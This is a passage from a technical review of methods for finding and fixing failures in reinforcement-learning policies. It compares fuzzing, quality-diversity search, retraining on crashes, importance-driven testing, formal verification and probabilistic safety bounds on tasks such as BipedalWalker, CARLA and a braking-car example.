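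Quality-diversity search divides behaviour into cells and keeps the best test case found so far in each cell. For the braking car, the cells might be ranges of speed and distance. A bad crash at 18 m/s could not then replace a milder one at 28 m/s, whereas in a single ranking it could. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* compares an archive of this kind with keeping the 2,500 hardest test cases. In a small version of Space Invaders, the archive's test cases led to about 31 distinct observations each, against 2.3 for the single ranking. In Breakout the archive did slightly worse, so the benefit depends on whether the cells separate behaviour in a way that matters for the task.

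### Twelve hours on three tasks

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared these five methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the team repeated every experiment five times. In MountainCar, the methods could change only the car's starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground described by 15 numbers. In CARLA, the methods could change 63 of the 66 numbers that describe a drive. The team used an updated version of MDPFuzz, citing Mazouni and Gotlieb's results.

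Two crashes counted as distinct if they had different starting states or followed different paths. A crash also had to pass the differential test against a stronger policy. In MountainCar, a "crash" means only that the car did not reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. The table gives the average results.

| Method | MountainCar: distinct crashes | BipedalWalker: tests run | BipedalWalker: distinct crashes | BipedalWalker: crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: distinct crashes | CARLA: crashes per 100 tests |
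|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 291 | 15.2 |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 195 | 9.0 |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 188 | 7.9 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 140 | 6.3 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 77 | 3.8 |

Random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, mainly because it spends no time guiding its search. On BipedalWalker it completed 60 times as many tests as SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time comparing runs. CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and the diffusion model also found fewer crashes per test than random testing, so their guidance didn't help even before counting the time it took.

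Failures were also common in these tasks. Before the comparison, the policies failed from 1.1% of random starts in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. If the walker had failed as rarely as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid (about once in 110,000 runs), random testing would have found about four failures instead of 8,026. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about very rare failures, which are the main reason to use a guided search.

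Some of the low counts are due to design choices. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so readily that they ran out of seeds within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repeat, which is the number of seeds it started with. This suggests that it drops a seed after one crash, which would cap its count at 1,000.

In CARLA, a test takes about 20 seconds, so the time spent on guidance matters much less. Every method completed between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests, and the ranking depended on how many of them ended in a crash. MDPFuzz's crash rate was more than twice that of random testing, but its results varied much more between repeats, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average, compared with 4.5% for random testing. With five repeats, the standard error of MDPFuzz's average is about 72 crashes, so its lead of 134 crashes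 is less than two standard errors.

### Many crashes, few kinds

The braking car's avoidable crashes all have the same cause, its fixed 30-metre braking point. A search could report thousands of distinct crashes, but an engineer would still have only one thing to fix. Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped the crashes by similarity and counted the groups. They examined four BipedalWalker crashes in detail. The two from one group were forward falls after the robot lost its footing at low speed, and the two from the other group were backward falls.

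On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into only 2.0 groups of behaviour on average, the lowest score in the study. Random testing's 157 crashes fell into 6.2 groups, and SeqDivFuzz's 77 into 8.4. This is probably because MDPFuzz alters its seeds only slightly and returns most often to the sensitive ones, so once it finds a crash, it produces many near-copies of it. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern in CARLA, where random testing found widely scattered failures while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters.

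But MDPFuzz did find varied crashes on BipedalWalker, where they fell into 13.0 groups, close to the 15.8 for random testing and the 16.4 for quality-diversity search. Crashes from CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and the diffusion model fell into 2.0 groups each. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting states on this task, with 8.0 groups, so varied starting states don't guarantee varied crashes.

Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the failing seeds of different methods. They conclude that the methods explore different regions, that any one method misses large areas, and that testers should combine them. Combining methods is sensible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. Two searches over continuous numbers will almost never produce exactly the same state, even if they find the same fault. The overlap was also close to zero in MountainCar, where the methods varied only the starting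 position and three of them found more than 5,000 crashes each. Those crashes probably come from the same few stretches of the hill. A better comparison would count how many groups of behaviour the methods share.

The near-zero overlap implies that no method came close to finding every failing state, because two searches that each found most of them would have found many of the same ones.

Raw failure counts can also mislead when nobody checks whether the states are solvable. *Reusable Test Suites* used MDPFuzz to collect failing states in four small arcade games, then tried other strong policies on them. At least one policy succeeded from 89% of the states in Seaquest but only 38% in Space Invaders, and the researchers suspect that many of the remaining states are impossible to solve. They also tested 20 separately trained policies on the solvable states. In Breakout, these policies failed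 24% of the time on average, so most of the failures were specific to the original policy. In Space Invaders, they failed 88% of the time, which suggests that the training process repeatedly produces the same weakness.

### Retraining on the crashes

Early results from retraining were encouraging. Pang and colleagues repaired a set of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They labelled the frames of the crash runs by hand with the best action, mixed them with ordinary runs and trained the networks further. The same 12-hour search found 139 crashes before the repair and 29 after. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. A study by He and colleagues reports that CureFuzz found 73% fewer crashes after they repaired policies using the crashes it had already found.

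In both cases, however, the researchers measured the improvement with the same search that had found the crashes used for retraining. A policy could pass such a test by improving on the states that search covers, even if it got worse on others.

Kang and colleagues checked for this on BipedalWalker. They fine-tuned the policy separately on each method's crashes, then ran all six methods on each resulting policy. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crash runs and 90,000 ordinary steps. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so about half of the training examples came from crash runs. The table shows the change in the number of crashes found in 12 hours.

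| Source of the crashes used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion model | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| Diffusion model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
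| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

When each method was used to test the policy retrained on the crashes it had found, quality-diversity search showed the largest drop, with 41.5% fewer crashes. But in that same policy, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than before retraining, and random testing found 15.1% more. Quality-diversity search showed even larger drops, of at least 51%, after retraining on crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz. Its crash count seems to fall sharply after almost any retraining, so it is a poor measure of whether a repair worked.

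Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was the only repair that reduced the number of crashes found by all six searches. Kang and colleagues' text gives the range of improvement as 17.5% to 79.5%, but their table shows a minimum of 2.0%. Retraining on crashes from random testing or MDPFuzz did nearly as well, with improvements under five of the six searches. The exception was SeqDivFuzz, which found 85 crashes before the repair and 98 or 105 after it. These counts are small, so the increases could be partly chance. A tester without a special search method could therefore have done reasonably well by retraining on crashes from random testing.

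The column for random testing matters most, because random starts are closest to the policy's normal operating conditions. On that measure, retraining on the crashes from CureFuzz, the diffusion model or quality-diversity search made the policy worse, by almost half for CureFuzz. Kang and colleagues suspect that these crashes include very abnormal situations, and that training on them makes the policy handle ordinary situations less well. They recommend choosing representative crashes and filtering out extreme ones.

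They also ran each repaired policy on the same 1,000 random starts as before. The original policy failed from 16 of them. Retraining on quality-diversity crashes fixed 12 of these failures but caused 15 new ones, for a total of 19. The MDPFuzz repair also fixed 12 but caused only 9. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the walker's environment is partly random.

A sample of 1,000 random starts is also too small to show which repairs helped. After retraining on crashes from random testing, the failure rate on these starts rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, yet 12 hours of random testing found 8.1% fewer crashes. Both tests measure failures from random starts, but the longer one is more reliable because it is based on thousands of crashes instead of a few dozen. Even so, the results come from one policy on one task. The counts before repair are also lower than in the main comparison (2,418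 instead of 7,330 for quality-diversity search), and Kang and colleagues don't explain why.

### Monitors trained on crashes

Researchers can also use the crashes to train a monitor, leaving the policy unchanged. For each method, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on the last 25 steps before the crashes that method found and on random 25-step stretches of safe runs. They then tested every classifier on the crashes from every method. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, and the false alarm rate was below 1% in most cases and never above 5.2%.

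The monitors transferred between methods far better than the repairs did. This is evidence against the idea that each method finds its own kind of crash, at least on BipedalWalker. But the monitors may have transferred only because robots look alike when they are about to fall. The last 25 steps end at the crash, so a classifier could score well by recognising a fall already in progress, when a warning is of little use. The study doesn't test how early the monitors could warn of a crash.

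Crashes also made up 30% of the test data, far more than in real use, so a monitor that never gave a warning would have been 70% accurate. In ordinary runs, the walker fails about 16 times in 1,000. If the monitor checked each run once, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms for those 16 failures. Checking at every step would give it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Repairing a policy from counterexamples

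Kang and colleagues trained on whole runs that ended in a crash, including the steps after the crash had become unavoidable. Another approach is to find the steps where a different action would still have helped and train on those.

An early version, *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021), searches for failures with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. This suits tests that take a lot of time or computation. The model predicts a safety score for every untried starting condition, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. If f* is the lowest score so far and f is the unknown score of a candidate, the method picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement, E[max(0, f* − f)]. Expected improvement can be high because the predicted score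 is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. After each failure, the search excludes the surrounding area so that it doesn't find the same failure again.

For each failing run, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta find the first state where the policy's action breaks the safety rule. They train a second policy starting from the states just before it, with a penalty for violations. They then update the original policy to act more like the second one near those states, using a rule that limits the size of each change. They wanted the original policy to learn to avoid the violations itself, rather than have the second policy take over in dangerous states.

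The second policy, trained only on the failing runs, had 145 failures in BipedalWalker when used alone. A policy trained from scratch with a penalty for violations had 45, and the refined policy had none. The final update took 20,000 training steps, compared with 8 million for retraining from scratch on ordinary and failing runs together. The refined policies for a cart with a pole and a lunar lander also had no failures. For the fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, the paper's results table lists 89 failures for the refined policy, but its text reports none. The final check used the same search as the repair, so it can't rule out the kind of side effect that Kang and colleagues found.

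*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with formal verification. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the speed is above a certain value. Each possible action therefore applies in a box-shaped region of states. The verifier takes the full set of permitted starting states, splits it along these boxes, applies the right action to each piece and calculates where the pieces can go next. When it can't calculate a piece exactly, it makes the piece slightly too large. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof for the chosen number of steps, but an "unsafe" verdict can occasionally be a false alarm.

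When a piece leaves the safe set, the program traces it back through earlier steps and starts half of the new training runs from the region it finds. The other half start normally, so that the policy can still handle ordinary states. After training, the program verifies the policy again and keeps the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one.

The right number of steps to go back depends on the task. König and colleagues use 10 steps for CartPole and all 200 for a version of MountainCar, where a failure to reach the goal may begin with any earlier decision. Ten steps would be too few for the braking car starting at 20 m/s, which makes a decision every tenth of a second. Ten steps before the collision, it would be 12.5 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 15 m/s, and it would need 22.5 metres to stop. Training from there would only teach it about crashes that no policy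 can avoid, because its mistake came 25 steps before the collision.

In MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs of the method produced a policy that the verifier could prove would reach the goal from every permitted start. None of the 12 original policies had passed this check. The same loop without counterexamples, which used only normal starts in training, succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the gain came from repeated training and verification. Adding counterexamples gave a smaller improvement.

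In CartPole, the verifier could initially prove an average of 64 safe steps out of 200. Training on counterexamples raised this average to at least 93. The loop without counterexamples took ten rounds to reach 85, while training on them took two. The verifier could not prove any policy safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. Training on counterexamples lowered the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500, while the loop without them ended at 477. König and colleagues think the score fell because their training runs stopped at 200 steps, while the score covers 500.

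Verification found weaknesses that a search could easily have missed. One CartPole policy had a nearly perfect average score, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe for 200 steps. When König and colleagues then sampled 100 million starting states, the policy failed from 12 of them. Verification also examines the whole set of permitted starting states after every repair, so failures can't move to an unchecked part of that set. However, it needs an accurate model of the environment and a small policy with few state variables, which none of the fuzzing methods require.

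## How much of a large state space can be checked?

The most thorough way to test a policy would be to divide the state space into cells and run a test in each one. The three tasks in the fuzzing comparison by Kang and colleagues have states with 2, 15 and 66 dimensions, which give 100, 10¹⁵ and 10⁶⁶ cells at ten values per dimension. In 12 hours, random testing completed about 445,000 tests of the walking robot, which has 15 dimensions, and 2,400 of the driving agent, which has 66. At that speed, testing every cell once would take about 3 million years for the robot. For the driving agent, even two values per dimension would give 7 × 10¹⁹ cells and take about 42 trillion years. Faster computers help very little, because a thousandfold speedup would only make up for three more dimensions at ten values each.

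Testing a random sample of cells is enough to estimate what share of them fail, and the accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. By the 3/n rule, 2,400 random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 1 cell in 800. But with 10⁶⁶ cells, that could still leave more than 10⁶³ that fail, and the tests don't show where they are. To conclude more, the tester has to know something about how the policy or the environment behaves between the tested points.

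### Few relevant dimensions, or smooth behaviour

Most of the 66 numbers may be irrelevant to a given failure. Suppose a crash happens whenever three of them, say the rain, the speed and a cyclist's position, each fall in one particular tenth of their range. On average, one random test in 1,000 then produces a crash, whatever the other 63 numbers are. The table shows how quickly this rate falls as a failure depends on more numbers.

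| Dimensions that must coincide | Chance that one random test hits the failure | Chance that 2,400 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | almost zero |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 79% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

Some coverage measures assume that failures have few causes. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, sorts each test by six features, such as the type of interaction and the level of risk. It counts how many values of each feature the tests include, and how many combinations of values for selected pairs of features. It counts pairs because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. Such a score is easy to compute and shows which combinations are missing, but a perfect score can still leave a lot untested. In the 66-dimensional example, 2,400 random tests would almost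 certainly include all 214,500 pairs of values, but would still have a 79% chance of missing a given combination of four values.

Spreading the tests out evenly is another option, but most of the evidence for it comes from problems with few dimensions. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), 96% of 73 simulation studies included two-dimensional problems, and at most four studies covered any given number of dimensions above four.

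Smooth behaviour also helps, because one test can cover nearby states. The braking car, starting more than 30 metres from the obstacle, stops 30 − v²/10 metres short of it. Below 17.3 m/s, each extra 1 m/s reduces this gap by at most 3.5 metres. A test at 15 m/s ends 7.5 metres short, so it also shows that the car is safe at speeds up to about 2.1 m/s (7.5/3.5) higher. The starting distance makes no difference beyond 30 metres, so this one test covers a large part of the plane of speeds and distances.

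If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, a test with margin m shows that every state within a distance of m/L is also safe. The tester needs to know L, and an estimate based on the tests could be too low because the margin may change faster in places they missed. The number of tests also still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even if each test covered half the range of every dimension, which would require an unusually smooth margin, covering the driving agent's 66 dimensions would take 2⁶⁶ tests.

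Neural networks can also change their decisions abruptly. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a small camera capsule through a simulated colon. The policy's input is a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. A bright top row means that the colon wall is close above, so the capsule must not steer upwards. The team found an input with a bright top row that made one policy steer upwards. Changing one of the 16 values by 0.18 made it choose a safe action. Any policy with discrete actions has to switch between them somewhere, but this switch happened inside the region where steering up is forbidden. A tester who had tried only the changed input could have wrongly concluded that nearby inputs were safe too.

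### Testing where the decision matters

A model of the environment gives the tester a more reliable kind of structure, because it shows which decisions can affect safety at all. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use this to choose where to query a policy. Their method, importance-driven testing, needs a complete model that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. It works as follows:

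1. For every state, calculate the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve from there. These are the optimistic and pessimistic bounds.
2. If the pessimistic bound meets the safety requirement, mark the state as safe. If the optimistic bound falls short of it, mark the state as failing.
3. Rank the states by how much a single decision there can matter.
4. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states, and delete from the model the actions it didn't choose there.
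5. Recalculate the bounds and repeat until they nearly meet in every state.

The rank of a state s is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the optimistic bound:

rank(s) = max over actions a and a′ of [ e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′) ]

Here e_opt(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s. Every deletion reduces the number of policies the model allows, so the optimistic bound can only fall and the pessimistic bound can only rise.

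Suppose the braking car makes a decision every tenth of a second. Before any query, the state at 42 metres and 20 m/s has an optimistic bound of 1 and a pessimistic bound of 0, because the policy may or may not brake in time. Its rank is 0, since the car can hold its speed for one more step and still stop. At 40 metres the rank is 1, because the car can avoid a collision only by braking immediately. The tester queries the policy there, gets "hold", and deletes "brake" from the model for that state, which lowers the state's optimistic bound to 0. Holding speed at 42 metres now leads to a certain collision, so the rank there rises to 1 and the tester queries that state next. The known unsafe region grows backwards in this way from the last point at which the car could have stopped.

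At speeds up to 15 m/s, the policy brakes in every state where braking is essential. Once the tester has confirmed this, the pessimistic bound rises to 1 in all the states further back. The tester doesn't need to query the policy at 60 metres, because whatever the policy does there, it will brake in time later. A few queries can therefore determine the outcome for a much larger number of states.

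Rupprecht and colleagues calculated a similar gap from the agent's own value estimates. Pranger's team calculated it from the model, so errors in the agent's estimates didn't affect it.

Pranger and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with 49 squares, where the agent can face in four directions, for a total of 196 states. The agent has to reach a goal without any risk of entering lava, and it can slip on the squares around the lava. The first agent they tested had always started from the same state in training. After 33 queries in five rounds, the method had proved 145 states safe and the other 51 unsafe. When the team chose queries at random but calculated the bounds in the same way, they had to query almost every state. For a second agent, trained from random starting states, one round was enough to prove it safe from every state where safety was possible.

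In a larger task, a drone flies past buildings in gusty wind and must stay safe with a probability of at least 95%. The model has 25,517 states. The team tested policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, for five levels of wind noise. At the three lower levels, the policies were safe from every state where any policy could be. At the two highest levels, they failed from 15 and 775 states where another policy could have stayed safe.

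Random testing was much less useful. At the second-highest level, 50,000 random queries produced 613 failed tests on average. At most about 30 of the tests would be expected to start in one of the 15 faulty states, so nearly all of the 613 must have started either in a hopeless state or in a safe one where the drone was unlucky. The tester cannot distinguish these cases using the failure count alone.

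### What clustering saves and what it gives up

The third task was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, each defined by the skier's position, tilt and speed. Querying every important state would take too long, so the team grouped similar states with a standard clustering algorithm. They ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each cluster and marked the whole cluster as unsafe if any run ended in a collision, or safe if none did. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this needed up to five times fewer tests, and the total time fell from 127 minutes to 86. The results suggested that the agent avoids collisions unless it starts too close to an obstacle.

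Clustering removes the guarantee, because four-fifths of the states in each cluster go untested. If a cluster of 25 states contains one faulty state, five tests miss it 80% of the time. If it contains five, the tests miss all of them 29% of the time. A missed fault can also affect other results, because the algorithm treats a cluster marked safe as a safe end point and may then wrongly conclude that earlier states are safe because they lead into it. Clustering can also label safe states unsafe, because one failure marks the whole cluster as unsafe. These errors don't reduce safety, but they add work. Larger clusters exaggerated the unsafe regions so much that the team needed more tests around them.

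Without clustering, the guarantee covers every state in the model, including those the tester never queried. It assumes that the model has the right outcomes and probabilities, and that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. If the model left out ice on the road, there could be a valid proof that the braking car is safe, and the car could still crash on ice.

The method reduces the number of queries, but the computer still has to process every state in the model, because each round recalculates the bounds for all of them. In the drone task with light wind, the analysis took 270 seconds, of which querying the policy took 0.02. Without ranking, the same analysis took 1,793 seconds. Recalculating the bounds is feasible for 2.2 million states but not for 10¹⁵. The method also needs a complete model, which doesn't exist for many driving simulators.

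### Proving that a single decision is safe

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs because it reasons about whole regions at once. In their survey of verification methods, Marzari and colleagues define the basic problem in terms of a policy network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to find an input x in X for which f(x) is in Y, or prove that none exists. The verifier needs no model of the environment, because it examines only one decision at a time.

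In the colonoscopy study, Corsi's team trained 5,000 policies and kept the best 300 from each of two training methods, a standard one and one that limits contact with the colon wall. Policies from both methods reached the end of every simulated colon. The team then used a verifier to check whether the policies obeyed four rules, each of which forbids steering towards a very bright side of the image.

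| Rule | Standard policies that break it | Constrained policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up if the top is bright | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Don't steer down if the bottom is bright | 246 | 198 |
| Don't steer left if the left side is bright | 80 | 53 |
| Don't steer right if the right side is bright | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four rules | 0 | 3 |

Corsi and colleagues call the three remaining policies completely safe, but the proof covers only images in which the relevant side has brightness values of at least 0.8 and other areas have values of at most 0.6. It doesn't apply to a wall with a brightness of 0.7, for example. It shows that the policy won't steer towards the bright side, but the capsule could still hit the wall because it is always moving forward. A violation can also be less serious than it looks, because the verifier considers every combination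 of brightness values in the region, including images that no colon would produce. However, when the team mapped one standard policy's violations in a simulated colon, many were at sharp bends.

Somebody also has to write the rules, deciding in advance which action is unsafe in which situation. For the braking car, a rule against holding speed at 45 metres and 20 m/s would be wrong, because the car can still stop in time if it brakes five metres later. Writing the correct rule requires the stopping-distance formula. When nobody knows the equivalent formula, a proof about single decisions may check the wrong rule.

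### Why exact answers take so long

Verifiers often calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. If the range of possible outputs contains no forbidden action, the proof is complete. However, the calculated ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two neurons both carry the value x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges will compute a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and handling each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers therefore keep splitting the input region until they can decide whether each piece is safe, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

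This growth reflects the difficulty of the problem. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that deciding whether any input in a region breaks a rule is NP-complete. Running the network once on a given input can confirm a violation, but no known algorithm can always find a violation, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. One source of difficulty is the most common type of neuron, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. An exact method may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and 100 neurons give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

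A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how often a policy breaks a rule. The verifier would report a policy as unsafe whether it broke the rule for a millionth of the inputs or a third of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines how to count the violating inputs, which would help engineers choose between policies or decide what to retrain. Counting is #P-complete. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a violation exists, because a count above zero means that one does, and computer scientists generally believe it is much harder.

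These results describe the worst case, but verifiers can answer many practical questions quickly. The survey reports good results on small, fully connected networks for tasks such as CartPole and aircraft collision avoidance. Methods that calculate approximate ranges handled larger sets of problems much better than exact solvers. The survey concludes that existing methods scale poorly to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

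### Mapping the unsafe inputs

Enumeration is the attempt to describe, not just count, all the inputs for which the policy chooses a forbidden action. An engineer can use the result to collect more training data in that region, or to hand control to a backup policy when the agent gets close to it. The survey compares an exact method with several approximate ones. PREMAP, one of the approximate methods, combines outer and inner estimates of the unsafe set, while RF-ProVe relies on sampling. The table shows some of the results. VCAS is a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and Dubins rejoin is a simulated flying task.

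| Task | Method | Share of the unsafe set found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. Most of that gain came from leaving the last tenth of the unsafe set uncovered, since PREMAP did the same without any error and was about 500 times faster than the exact method. Accepting an error of 0.06% made the calculation another 43 times faster. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), which introduced RF-ProVe, set a goal of at least 90% coverage for this task, so the 90% figure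 was a target rather than a limit of the methods.

The missing tenth is a more serious problem than the error. RF-ProVe guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that almost all of each region it reports is unsafe. If an engineer uses those regions as a list of places for the agent to avoid, an error of 0.06% means that the agent occasionally avoids a harmless state. But the agent will treat the unsafe inputs in the missing tenth as safe.

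If a method lists safe regions instead of unsafe ones, an omission only makes the agent too cautious, but a region wrongly listed as safe can make it trust an unsafe input. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a sampling method that returns a set of boxes in the input space. With a chosen probability, at most a small share of each box is unsafe. Because exact counting is so slow, the researchers used it to check this guarantee for only one network, where it held for all 252 boxes.

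The guarantee limits the share of each box that is unsafe, not how often the agent will encounter the unsafe part. If 0.1% of a box is unsafe and the agent's route passes through that part, the agent could choose a forbidden action on every run.

### Proofs about whole runs

To prove that a policy never crashes, a verifier has to follow the policy and the environment together. König and colleagues did this by calculating, step by step, which states the agent could reach. The survey identifies scale as the main obstacle. Each step makes the calculated set slightly too large, the excess accumulates, and splitting the set to reduce the excess uses more memory. König and colleagues' verifier usually ran out of memory even on CartPole, which has only four state variables. Constraints on a whole run, such as an average speed limit, add to the problem because the verifier must also track how much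 of the requirement the agent has met. According to the survey, researchers don't yet have standard benchmarks for comparing these methods.

A barrier certificate can show that an agent never reaches a fail state without following the run step by step. It is a function B of the state that is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every fail state. If the policy never takes the agent from a state where B is at least zero to one where B is negative, the agent cannot reach a fail state, however long it runs.

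For a car with the same brakes as the braking car, B = d − v²/10 works, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. Braking shortens d and the stopping distance v²/10 by the same amount, so B doesn't change. Holding speed lowers B by the distance travelled. If a policy holds speed only when B is larger than the distance it will cover before its next decision, and brakes otherwise, it can never make B negative. The policy under test does make B negative. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, B is 0, and holding speed for a tenth of a second lowers it to −2.

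This proof takes a few lines because the car has a simple formula. For most trained policies, researchers have to learn B from data, usually as another neural network, and then verify that network too. The survey says this moves the difficulty without removing it.

### Searching where a proof found nothing

Some methods combine a proof about a simplified model with a search in the real simulator. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only recorded runs of the policy to build the model. A program groups similar states from those runs and draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups. A second network, the risk critic, estimates the future safety cost of each state and action, and the program marks groups with high estimates as unsafe. A model checker then calculates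 whether the agent has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group.

If the model checker finds no violation, the search runs the policy from each of the recorded states with the highest risk. At every step, the program uses five networks to measure how unfamiliar the state is. If the state is too familiar, the program alters it in the direction that makes the policy's value estimate less consistent with what happens next. The aim is to reach states that are risky and poorly represented in the recorded runs.

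The team ran the search even when the model checker had already found violations, to see what it would add. The checker found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks. With a budget of 100 runs, the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task. In the third task, choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, a fuzzing method found the most violations, 100, but stayed closer to the recorded data.

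These counts may not match actual failures, because the search records a violation when the risk critic's estimate passes a threshold, whether or not the agent would crash. The critic is a learned model, and the altered states may be far from its training data. The altered states may also be impossible. The team treats a large distance from the recorded data as a sign of novelty, but a patient with an impossible combination of glucose levels would also be far from that data.

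The comparison does show that checking the simplified model can miss many violations. When the team added a safety shield, which hands control to a cautious policy in risky states, the model checker found no violations in either the maze or the navigation task, but the search found 63 and 57, respectively. The simplified model is a graph that only roughly copies the policy. Its action matched the policy's in 83% of the groups of states in the navigation task, but in only 37% in the insulin task. With a cruder grouping of states, the actions matched even less often, and the checker found two violations in the navigation task and none in the other two tasks.

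Le and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the method misses an existing violation with a probability of at most δ. It depends on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group that the program has marked as high-risk.
- The risk critic's estimate is within a fixed error of the true value for every state and action.
- The five networks recognise unfamiliar situations, except with probability δ.

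The first assumption takes as given much of what a tester wants to find out, and it is hard to accept for a graph that matches the policy's action in 37% of cases. The second requires learned estimates to be accurate in unfamiliar states, where they are least reliable. The argument also depends on the search visiting every unfamiliar region, although the search has a limited budget and starts from recorded states. The guarantee is best read as a list of what would have to be true for the search to be complete. The violations the search finds are useful leads for a tester to confirm with ordinary rollouts.

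### Safety bounds from sampled runs

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) doesn't require a model of the environment, and replaces the exact barrier certificate with one that may be wrong to a limited extent. Guarantees of this type are called "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the policy may violate the constraint with probability up to ε, and "probably" means that this limit is wrong with probability at most δ.

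One method collects N runs of the policy and labels each whole run as safe or unsafe, which lets it handle constraints such as a limit on average speed. A variational autoencoder compresses each state into a short vector. The method then fits two barriers, both linear functions of that vector. One encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other encloses a more generous estimate. Together they give lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

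The bounds come from a theorem about fitting a rule to random samples. If the rule has m adjustable parameters and k of the N runs violate it, ε is a valid bound when

C(k + m − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i running from 0 to k + m − 1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one parameter and no violations, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which is the calculation behind the 3/n rule. For the study's values of N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.7%. For a barrier with 11 parameters, the bound would be about 2.4%, because a more flexible barrier can fit the sampled runs by chance.

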